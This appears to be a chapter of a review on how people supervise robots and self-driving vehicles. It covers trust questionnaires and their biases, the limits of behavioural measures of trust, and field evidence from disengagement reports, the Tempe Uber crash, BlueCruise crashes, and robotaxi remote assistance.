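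## Questionnaires and behavioural measures of trust

Researchers often use trust to explain why supervisors intervene or hold back. Dixon and colleagues, for instance, suggested that obvious false alerts might have lowered students' trust in an aid as a whole. Testing such an explanation requires a measure of trust that is separate from the behaviour being explained. Researchers can ask people how much they trust a robot or infer it from what people do, but the two methods often give different results.

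### Trust and calibration

Lee and See (2004) gave the most common definition of trust in automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, separates this attitude from the impressions that lead to it and the behaviour that follows. A supervisor first forms an impression of the robot from what it does, how it works and why it was built. The resulting trust, together with the risk the supervisor perceives, influences what they do, and the outcome then changes their impression of the robot.

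Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the robot's real ability. People who trust a robot too much will leave it alone when it needs help, and those who trust it too little will waste effort on it. Ososky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

The obstacle game shows why. The table covers 100 encounters in which the robots overlook 20 obstacles. As before, a crash counts as 1 and a removal as 0.5. All three supervisors read the robots' movements equally well (d′ = 2), and each uses the best threshold for the failure rate they expect.

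| Believed failure rate | Failures caught | Unneeded interventions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (too much trust) | 6.4 | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| 20% (calibrated) | 12.4 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
| 40% (too little trust) | 15.7 | 9.2 | 16.7 |

The supervisor who trusts the robots too much makes the fewest unneeded interventions and has the worst score.

### The main questionnaires

| Questionnaire | Format | Sample item | Typical use |
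|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray (1996) | One rating of trust on a 100-point scale, and one of confidence in that rating | Overall trust in the machine | Industrial machinery |
| Jian and colleagues (2000) | 12 statements rated from 1 to 7 | "I am wary of the system" | Any automated system, after a session |
| Schaefer (2016) | 40 percentages, or 14 in the short form | "What % of the time will this robot malfunction" | Robots, before and after people work with them |
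| Ullman and Malle's multi-dimensional measure | 16 descriptions, which people may skip if they do not apply | "This robot is honest" | Robots that people may judge morally as well as practically |

Muir's earlier work also led to a four-item scale by Lee and Moray, with one question each on predictability, dependability, faith and overall trust. Kohn and colleagues note that many researchers keep only the question on overall trust. A single question is quick enough to repeat during a task, but researchers usually have to leave longer questionnaires until the session ends.

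Jian and colleagues' checklist has five negative statements, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven positive ones, such as "The system is dependable". To get one trust score, researchers subtract each negative rating from 8 and then average all 12 numbers.

Schaefer cut 172 candidate items to 40. People estimate how often the robot will "function successfully", "protect people" or "tell the truth", and the score is a percentage. Researchers could use single items to measure calibration. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time and a supervisor estimates 95%, the supervisor is overestimating it by 15 points. The overall score doesn't allow this comparison because it also includes how often the robot will be "friendly" or "lifelike". Scores from 1 to 7 are even harder to compare with a success rate, since there is no way to tell whether a 5 is too much trust in a robot that succeeds 80% of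 the time.

Ullman and Malle's measure covers four qualities: being capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. The first two clearly matter to a supervisor, but people are less sure that the others apply to a machine. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues had 78 people rate an evacuation robot on one of several questionnaires and let them mark items as not applicable. On average, people marked 34% of the sincere and ethical items as not applicable to robots in general, compared with 7% of the capable and reliable ones. Almost half marked "principled" as not applicable. The answers changed when the researchers described a humanoid robot playing a game, so an item that makes sense for one robot may not make sense for another.

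None of these four questionnaires mainly measures how a robot's movement makes people feel. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) contrasts the judgments of performance in Schaefer's questionnaire with a scale for industrial robots that includes the item "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". This unease seems closer to what prompts a supervisor to step in, and someone can feel it about a robot they consider reliable.

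The HRI Scale Database, which Saad, Roesler and colleagues described in 2026, rates questionnaires on how well their developers documented them. In its entries, the checklist meets 46% of the criteria (*Trust in Automation*, 2025), Schaefer's scale 31% (*Trust Perception Scale-HRI*, 2024), the multi-dimensional measure 62% and the industrial scale 85%. These scores do not measure how well the questionnaires work. The checklist scores lower partly because Jian and colleagues reported no test of reliability or validity in 2000, but other researchers have since tested both.

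### Positive bias

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey's scores skew towards positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used the survey unaltered. But *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of a weather-hazard aid for aviation, found no unusual skew in the scores of nearly 300 people.

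The aviation result doesn't rule out a bias that raised everybody's score by the same amount, because the shape of the distribution would stay the same. Such a bias would matter little when comparing two robots, since it would affect both scores equally, but it would matter more when judging whether supervisors trust a robot too much.

The item "I am familiar with the system" causes a separate problem because familiarity alone can raise the trust score. If a supervisor's answer moves from 1 to 7 as they get to know a robot, their overall score rises by half a point, even if every other answer stays the same. In the aviation study, average scores for the most basic and most advanced versions of the aid differed by only slightly more, 0.56. A rise in trust scores over several sessions may therefore partly reflect growing familiarity.

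### Is distrust just low trust?

Averaging the checklist's positive and negative items makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues thought it was, because their ratings of the two correlated at about −0.95. More recent studies suggest that trust and distrust are less closely related.

In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars that performed well or badly. In one, a car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70. A statistical model that treated them as two separate factors fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, although it missed one of the researchers' targets for a good fit. They therefore advise against combining trust and distrust into a single score.

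Two supervisors can get the same overall trust score for very different reasons. Suppose a new supervisor knows almost nothing about a robot and gives every item a 2. An experienced supervisor knows that the robot is excellent in open corridors but dangerous near glass doors, and averages 5 on the positive items and 6.2 on the negative ones. Both get an overall score of 3.67. The new supervisor needs information about the robot, while the experienced one may already know exactly when to watch it.

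However, Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for two factors. All the distrust items are negative statements, which people sometimes misread or answer differently from positive ones. The two factors could therefore reflect the wording of the items rather than two separate attitudes. Adding an item such as "The system is unreliable", which expresses low trust in negative words, would help to test this. If wording is the cause, the new item should group with the distrust items.

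*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) also found two groups of items, but "I am wary of the system" belonged partly to both. This is a problem for research on supervision, because a wary supervisor may be doing the job well. McGrath and colleagues still averaged all 12 items and concluded that the checklist is valid and reliable. They also developed a three-item version for repeated use.

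In the first of their studies, 270 people read about an AI system that had performed well or badly. Trust was between 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations higher when the system had performed well. Together with a few other variables, trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use the system. But people stated these intentions just after completing the checklist, and nobody had to act on them, so the result doesn't show that the checklist can predict when a supervisor will take over from a robot.

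Researchers continue to adapt the checklist in ways these studies do not cover. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) describes a four-item version for robots that contains only positive statements, so it cannot distinguish a supervisor who distrusts a robot from one who has no opinion of it.

### What behaviour reveals about trust

Behavioural measures do not depend on how questions are worded and do not interrupt the task, but the same behaviour can have several causes. In the obstacle game, the supervisor in the earlier table who believes that robots overlook 40% of obstacles should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds 1.5. A supervisor who knows that the true rate is 20%, but thinks a crash is about 3.7 times as bad as a removal rather than twice, should use the same threshold. If they see the same movements, the two will intervene at the same moments, although the first distrusts the robots and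 the second is cautious.

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over often | Distrust | Spare time, easy takeovers, fear of a crash, confidence in one's own skill |
| Taking over late | Trust | Heavy workload, slow controls, waiting for clearer evidence |
| Looking at the robot often | Distrust | Little else to look at, or instructions to watch |
| Checking the robot's work | Distrust | Boredom, or checks that take little effort |

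Kohn and colleagues' review includes evidence that factors other than trust can affect how often people check a machine or take over from it. Busy people may leave a machine alone because they have no attention to spare, and people with too little to do may check it routinely. People also tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, so a supervisor who gets better at driving a robot by hand may take over more often without trusting the robot any less. Studies of response time as a measure of trust have given mixed results, and some researchers advise caution in using it.

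Gaze can be a misleading measure of trust, even though a supervisor who trusts a robot has less reason to watch it. In the test-track experiments described earlier, nearly all the drivers watched the road during the last two seconds, and everyone who crashed reported high trust afterwards. A researcher with only the gaze recordings might have concluded that these drivers distrusted the car.

The consequences of the alternative can also affect a person's decision more than trust does. Ososky and colleagues point out that a soldier might always send a robot to deal with a bomb, however confident the soldier is of disarming it by hand. They also mention a soldier in Iraq who ran through machine-gun fire to "rescue" a robot. Researchers who counted this as an ordinary intervention would learn very little about whether the soldier trusted the robot to do its job.

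Trust ratings and behaviour generally correlate, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, but the strength of the relationship varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and others in which ratings and behaviour differed considerably. Kohn and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure together.

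Experiments could also separate the causes of frequent intervention. If supervisors step in often out of caution, reducing the penalty for a crash should make them intervene less. If they step in out of boredom, giving them a second task should reduce their interventions. If they distrust the robot because they overestimate how often it fails, accurate information about its record should do the same. Few studies of supervisors have varied all three, so a high rate of intervention alone is poor evidence of distrust.

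### Performance and trust

Two reviews led by Peter Hancock combined results from many studies to find out what affects trust in robots. The first, in 2011, found that the robot's characteristics mattered most, followed by the environment, as Ososky and colleagues report. The second, in 2021, covered 142 studies with 7,458 participants. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) gives its main correlations with trust:

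| Factor | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.60 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as transparency and human-like features | 0.45 |
| The person's ability | 0.27 |
| The person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.60 means that performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust, which is a lot for a single factor but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the correlation may come from the questionnaires. Many of the items in Schaefer's questionnaire are about performance, so a robot that performs better will almost automatically get a higher trust score.

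People's behaviour can be much less sensitive to a robot's performance. In a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and the experimenters then simulated a fire with artificial smoke and an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot during the simulated emergency, although half had just seen it guide them badly. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues based their evacuation scenario on this experiment. In their version, the robot enters the wrong room and spins in two circles on the way to the meeting. After the alarm, it leads the person away from a lit exit sign.

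Participants may have followed the robot because they trusted it too much, which is the usual interpretation, but they might also have assumed that an emergency robot had information they lacked, or that no experimenter would lead them into a real fire. The result also can't show whether the bad guidance lowered trust, because everyone in both groups followed the robot, and a person whose trust had fallen by half might still have done so. Only 13 people were in the group that saw the robot fail, so the true rate of following could be as low as about 75%.

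### How trust changes during a session

A questionnaire at the end of a session can miss most of the changes in trust during it. Suppose two supervisors each work with a robot for ten minutes and start with trust at 5 out of 7. The first sees a failure after two minutes, drops to 2 and climbs steadily back to 5 over the next six minutes. The second sees the same failure after eight minutes, drops to 2 and recovers at the same rate, reaching 3 by the end. The first supervisor gives the higher final rating (5 against 3) despite having lower average trust over the session (4.1 against 4.5).

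Questionnaires given at the end of a task can miss changes in trust during it, so some researchers ask people at intervals whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Desai and colleagues used this method in a 2013 experiment with a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. When reliability dropped early, trust fell, but questionnaires at the end of the run did not show the loss. They also found that displaying the robot's confidence changed how people divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of trust.

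Bad experiences also seem to lower trust more than equally good ones raise it, a finding that *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* attributes to Hancock's 2021 review. People could therefore trust a robot with an even mix of successes and failures less than its record deserves.

Chen and colleagues developed a model in which trust is a hidden state that the robot's software estimates from what the person does. They tested it on a task in which a robot cleared objects from a table and the person could intervene. The estimate depends on both whether the person intervenes and what is at stake. As an invented example, suppose people with high trust take over 5% of the time for a plastic bottle and 40% for a glass, while people with low trust do so 50% and 90% of the time. If high and low trust are equally likely at first, a takeover for the bottle raises the probability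 of low trust to 91%, but a takeover for the glass raises it only to 69%, because even people who trust the robot often prefer to move the glass themselves.

The researchers tested the model with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, and sometimes adjusted people's trust by deliberately failing. Maximising trust did not always produce the best team performance. However, the method depends on correct assumptions about why people intervene. If someone takes over because they are bored, and the model leaves out boredom, the software will wrongly treat the takeover as a sign of distrust.

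### Do fewer unneeded interventions mean more trust?

McPherson and colleagues treated unneeded interventions as a sign that people lacked trust, so they measured increases in trust by how much these interventions decreased. They also used the total number of interventions to estimate mental strain. In their 2018 user study, people made fewer unneeded interventions with the robots that turned earlier, but their trust ratings did not rise significantly.

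The study may have been too small to detect a change in the ratings. The reported statistic, F(1,9) = 1.86, implies that the test used ratings from ten people and that the difference was about 0.43 standard deviations. If the true difference were this large, an experiment with ten people would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 45 people.

But people could have intervened less without any change in trust. The safe-set model had predicted about as large a fall in interventions even if supervisors' mental models and thresholds stayed the same, because the robots would spend less time in positions that alarmed people.

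Supervisors may even have been right to keep their trust the same. Every team in the experiment overlooked one obstacle in five, so a supervisor whose trust was well calibrated had no reason to think the robots that turned earlier were better at detecting obstacles. Their behaviour was easier to interpret, but a rating of trust in their ability might not reflect this.

In the 2026 Spot experiment by Jiang and colleagues, learned alerts significantly reduced workload but did not significantly change trust. The robot used the same navigation software in every session, so the alerts spared people some monitoring without making the robot any better at getting itself out of trouble. There was therefore little reason for trust in the robot itself to rise.

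Low statistical power is also a less convincing explanation here. Average trust was only about 0.14 standard deviations higher with learned alerts than with no alerts. If a person's ratings in two sessions correlated at 0.5, it would take nearly 400 people to detect such a small difference reliably. The true effect could be larger, but the results give little sign that the small sample hid a big increase in trust. Trust may also have risen during the sessions and been missed by the questionnaires at the end, as in Desai and colleagues' experiment.

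A follow-up to the safe-set study could test whether working with robots that turn early changes the supervisors. One group would work with these robots and then go back to the standard ones, while a control group used standard robots throughout. If the first group then made fewer unneeded interventions, their trust, mental model or threshold for intervening would probably have changed. If both groups intervened equally often, the earlier improvement probably came from how the robots moved. Counting missed failures as well would show whether people had come to trust the robots too much.

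## Evidence from deployed vehicles and robots

In most of the experiments so far, a supervisor's mistakes could at worst lose points, delay a robot or let a car hit an inflatable car, but a mistake in supervising a deployed vehicle can result in someone's death. Supervisors of deployed vehicles also work full shifts, up to 12 hours at one company, and many have had far more training than a minute of keyboard practice. Field records can therefore show how people behave with machines that they supervise every day and that almost always work.

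Field records seldom show what the machine would have done if no one had intervened. They also cover crashes more thoroughly than other events, because investigators mostly examine crashes, while companies choose much of what they publish about everything else. The best-documented cases involve road vehicles, which regulators require companies to report on.

### California's disengagement reports

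Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a *safety driver* behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. Since 2014, California has required these companies to report their *disengagements*, occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

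The state's reporting form has a column for what initiated each disengagement, such as the automated system or the test driver. A disengagement initiated by the system is a kind of alert, while one initiated by the driver is an intervention. The column doesn't show whether the takeover was needed. The software may give up control in a situation it would have handled, and a driver may take over a second before the software would have alerted them.

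The California DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". For example, three companies could use identical cars that need help once every 10,000 miles and still report different numbers because their safety drivers behave differently.

| Safety drivers | Needed takeovers per 10,000 miles | Unneeded takeovers per 10,000 miles | Misses per 10,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
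|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and patient | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1,667 |
| Attentive and cautious | 1 | 20 | 0 | 476 |
| Inattentive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20,000 |

The company with the most dangerous supervision has by far the best figure.

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the self-driving company Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which means disengagements became roughly three times as frequent. Nuro's software may have got worse, but the company may also have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. Nuro has also told the US Senate that it has driven 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. That record doesn't show whether the software got worse either, because safety drivers may have prevented some incidents.

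Even California's test-mile totals are hard to compare from year to year. Companies drove 9,068,861 test miles in 2022–23, 36% of them without anyone at the wheel (The Robot Report, *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023*, 2024). The following year they drove 4,498,066, and the driverless share was 12% (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). Companies also don't have to report disengagements once they move from a testing permit to a deployment permit, so the most mature services drop out of the record. Waymo's robotaxis cover more than four million miles a week across several US cities, so in three weeks they drive further than all the companies testing in California reported for the latest year.

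Companies may also differ in what they count. In a letter about remote staff, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to disengage the system about 30 times a day. At that rate, one operator would disengage it 6,000 times in 200 working days, yet Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of its 2020 testing, which covered more than 600,000 miles. Perhaps nearly all of the operator's interventions were routine and fell outside the state's definition. If so, the published number depends mostly on which interventions a company decides meet that definition.

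A company could check whether each takeover was necessary by replaying it in simulation without the human. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, already rebuilds poorly handled remote-assistance sessions in simulation to train its staff, and Waymo trains its remote staff on playbacks of recorded events. Neither company has told the Senate what share of its interventions proved necessary.

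California has proposed replacing disengagement reports with other measures, including hard braking. A braking event would count if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The new measures would depend less on the supervisor's caution, because a gentle precautionary takeover would no longer count. But the change would remove the main public record of when safety drivers step in.

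### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had video of the safety driver and data from the car, so it could compare what the car detected with where the driver was looking. Most of the times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and the rest come from Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*.

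| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian. It never correctly identifies her as one or predicts her path |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The system keeps changing its classification of her, and restarts its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | The system plans to steer around her as if she were not moving |
| 1.2 | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but does not brake hard |
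| About 1 | The safety driver looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The system alerts the safety driver that it is slowing down |
| 0.02 | The safety driver begins to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The car was travelling at 45 mph and was more than 100 metres away when its sensors first detected the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the driver had spent a long time looking towards a mobile phone at the bottom of the centre console. Fortune (2019) reported that the phone was playing a video.

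The Tempe driver took about a second to respond after looking up, which is not slow. The line that Engström and colleagues fitted to ordinary rear-end conflicts gives the same response time for a danger that takes about three-quarters of a second to become clear. The failure in Tempe therefore differed from those on the test track, where drivers watched an object approach and expected the car to deal with it.

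The car could do little to make up for a distracted driver. Uber's system could not brake hard to reduce the force of a crash it judged unavoidable, and relied on the safety driver to do so. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had disabled their own system's emergency manoeuvres because they were known to behave erratically. This prevented needless braking, but left one person to handle every real emergency. The alert gave the driver a fifth of a second, which is too little time for anyone to respond.

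According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the driver, distracted by a phone throughout the trip, failed to monitor the road and the system. It called this distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely when it usually works. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to counter complacency. Uber's self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, Fortune reported. A second person could have watched the road and would have made it harder for the driver to use a phone unnoticed.

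The evidence for complacency is less direct than the evidence for distraction. The video shows where the driver looked but not why, and some people look at their phones even when driving ordinary cars. The crash came only 19 minutes into the autonomous drive, and the driver had been distracted throughout the trip, so the distraction doesn't fit a gradual loss of vigilance during a shift. If complacency was the cause, it had probably developed over earlier drives.

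Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This claim is hypothetical, and Uber had an obvious interest in making it. It also concerns only the new software; the old software clearly needed a human to intervene.

### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Many more people now supervise automation in their own cars. *Partial driving automation* steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart in 2024. Both involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel.

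In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the stopped car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford was doing 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone when it hit a stationary car and pushed it into a second one, killing the drivers of both stationary cars. Neither Ford recorded any braking or steering by the driver or the system before impact.

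In each case, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier. This is nearly the same hazard that Victor and colleagues staged on their test track. The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen and relied too heavily on the automation. It found that the Philadelphia driver failed to respond because of the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The Philadelphia crash had so many causes that it is weak evidence of how automation affects a sober driver.

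Ford's cars have a camera that monitors the driver's gaze and triggers a warning if the driver looks away for too long. The NTSB found that even a brief glance at the road reset the timer. Suppose the warning comes after five seconds of looking away. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second would watch the road only a tenth of the time and never get a warning. At the speed of the San Antonio crash, the car would travel 150 metres each time the driver looked away. A system that added up the time spent looking away over the last minute would detect this driver. The NTSB called for monitoring that accounts for such patterns.

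The Philadelphia crash also showed that Ford's camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Any researcher who uses gaze direction to measure attention would have the same problem.

A supervisor can also cause a crash by intervening. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but NTSB investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, as Condon reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Counting interventions only as needed or unneeded does not distinguish those that create the danger. If investigators had relied on the driver's account, they would have recorded that the automation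 failed and its supervisor failed to intervene.

Data of this kind are often missing. The NTSB found that Ford's cars did not send the company direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may therefore appear to have more crashes. The NTSB concluded that the federal crash data are probably incomplete.

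### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Companies that remove the safety driver still employ people to help the vehicles from a distance. In *remote assistance*, a person gives information or advice while the software continues to drive. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they organise this work. Aurora, a self-driving truck company, replied that its staff respond only when a truck requests help and that they cannot steer, brake or accelerate it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The table combines the seven replies with figures for communication delay from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office.

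| Company | How contact usually starts | Can staff drive the vehicle? | One-way communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Truck requests help | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Vehicle proposes an action for staff to approve | No | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Vehicle stops and requests help | No | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Vehicle meets an uncertain situation | No | 200 ms |
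| Tesla | Vehicle or passenger requests help | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Vehicle requests information | No, except for an emergency tool not yet used on the road | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Vehicle requests help | No | At worst 333 ms |

Nearly all of the supervision in these deployments is robot-gated, meaning that the software determines when to request a person's help. Waymo wrote that its staff do not monitor vehicles for signs that they need help, and that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. Staff therefore have little opportunity to make the unneeded interventions that McPherson and colleagues counted, or to notice a failure that the software has missed. How cautious a Waymo agent is can affect the answer to a request, but not whether the vehicle sends one.

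The delay in the table covers only the signal's travel time. The whole exchange, including the time a person takes to look and reply, takes "a matter of seconds" on average at Waymo. Markey's office argued that the differences in delay reveal a lack of safety standards, and cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous. For advice to a stationary car, a quarter of a second matters much less than whether the advice is right. The delay would matter more if the car were moving and acted on old information, which is why the companies emphasise that their software checks all advice against current conditions.

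Waymo also wrote that its software sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and that it resolves the vast majority of them before a person answers. Those requests are false alerts in the sense used here, though minor ones. Because the car keeps working on the problem while it waits, Waymo can see whether it needed help, which is rarely possible with field data. Waymo has not published the numbers. It would be useful to know whether agents become less careful when most of the requests they receive turn out not to need an answer.

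### How many vehicles each person supports

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff step in. Waymo also treats its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but its published figures allow an estimate. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Not all of those vehicles would be on the road at once, so the ratio in operation would be lower.

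This is far more than the four or five robots in the earlier queueing example, but the work is also very different. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's cars make more than 400,000 trips a week, which leaves less than two minutes of an agent's time per trip. If each request took 30 seconds, the agents could answer at most about three and a half per trip. They can't be supervising every trip constantly, but they could be giving almost no help or answering several requests on every trip. Without the number of requests, nobody outside the company can calculate the cars' neglect time.

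The kind of help that vehicles need also changes as they improve. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These shares don't show whether the total number of requests fell, but they suggest that staff now spend most of their time on other problems. Training and experience from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the job.

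The companies try to prevent fatigue in different ways. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Tesla's remote staff typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. None of the replies includes measurements of how accuracy changes during a shift, although several of the companies record every session and could calculate this.

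### A wrong answer about a school bus

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

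The car had been right to stop, and the agent made it do the wrong thing. Waymo, like the other companies, later assured the Senate that its software can reject bad advice. But the agent could serve as a check on the software's judgment only if the software accepted the agent's answer. If its confidence had been high enough to reject a "No", there would have been little reason to send the question. The assurance is more convincing for advice that would lead to a collision than for answers about what something means, because the car's sensors can independently detect a likely collision.

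Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agent was in Michigan, and only Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, hold Philippine licences. A delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't hide signals that stayed on throughout. Four human drivers passed the bus after the car stopped and before the agent answered, which may have made the signals appear to be off. Waymo assesses its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, which could also encourage hasty answers. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it released these details in March.

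The January incident came a month after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, following earlier cases in which its cars passed school buses. Reports of such cases continued, and by November federal regulators were investigating whether the update had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A record that listed only the car's behaviour would make the January incident look like another software failure.

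Remote staff also deal with the aftermath of crashes. The NTSB found that when a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had already braked by itself, as remote assistance is too slow to do more than help afterwards in an emergency like this.

Some failures never appear in crash statistics. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but notes that this figure leaves out cars that block ambulances or pass school buses. In July 2026, the federal road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may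 not cause a collision and may not detect a problem, so it may not request help. The article calls for regulators to define what remote staff may authorise and how companies must log it. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Markey's similar demand for federal oversight.

### When remote staff take the wheel

Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi only after other options have failed. They can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this because moving a badly placed car remotely is quicker than waiting for somebody to reach it.

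Tesla robotaxis have crashed at least twice in Austin while remote operators were driving them, both times with a safety monitor and no passengers in the car. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that in July 2025 the monitor requested help, and the remote operator then drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph.

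Low speed only partly offsets the delay in remote driving. If the video took a quarter of a second to reach the operator, the operator took one second to react and the command took a quarter of a second to return, a car moving at 9 mph would travel 6 metres before it began to brake. Tesla, the company for which this delay matters most, did not disclose its actual figure to the Senate.

Two people were in a position to prevent each crash, and neither did. The monitor may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle, just as drivers on the test track assumed that the car could, but the published descriptions are too short to establish this. Markey had asked every company to describe any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla's reply of March 2026 omitted that question, although both crashes had already happened.

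### Comparing the field with the laboratory

In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earlier than experienced people. Data from deployed vehicles and robots neither confirm nor contradict this. California's disengagement rates don't separate new safety drivers from experienced ones, so a company that hires many new drivers might report more disengagements even if its cars have not changed. Remote assistants who have to wait for a request can't step in early as the novices did. Companies also select and remove staff, so a difference between new and experienced staff would partly reflect who had been allowed to stay. Waymo, for example, requires a clean driving record for five years and a test for each type of request, and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake.

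The Tempe and San Antonio crashes fit the theory that people monitor reliable automation less over time, but they are weak evidence for it, since investigators chose these cases because somebody died. To find out whether automation makes drivers look away more, researchers also need to know how often the same people look away when driving by hand, and how often they do so without crashing. *Naturalistic studies*, which film ordinary drivers for weeks or months, can measure both. The most useful measures, taken in the first week and again several weeks later, would be the share of time drivers spend looking away, the length of their longest glances and how soon they take over after a hazard appears. Even then, drivers who choose to use automation on quiet motorways may look away more because the road is easy.

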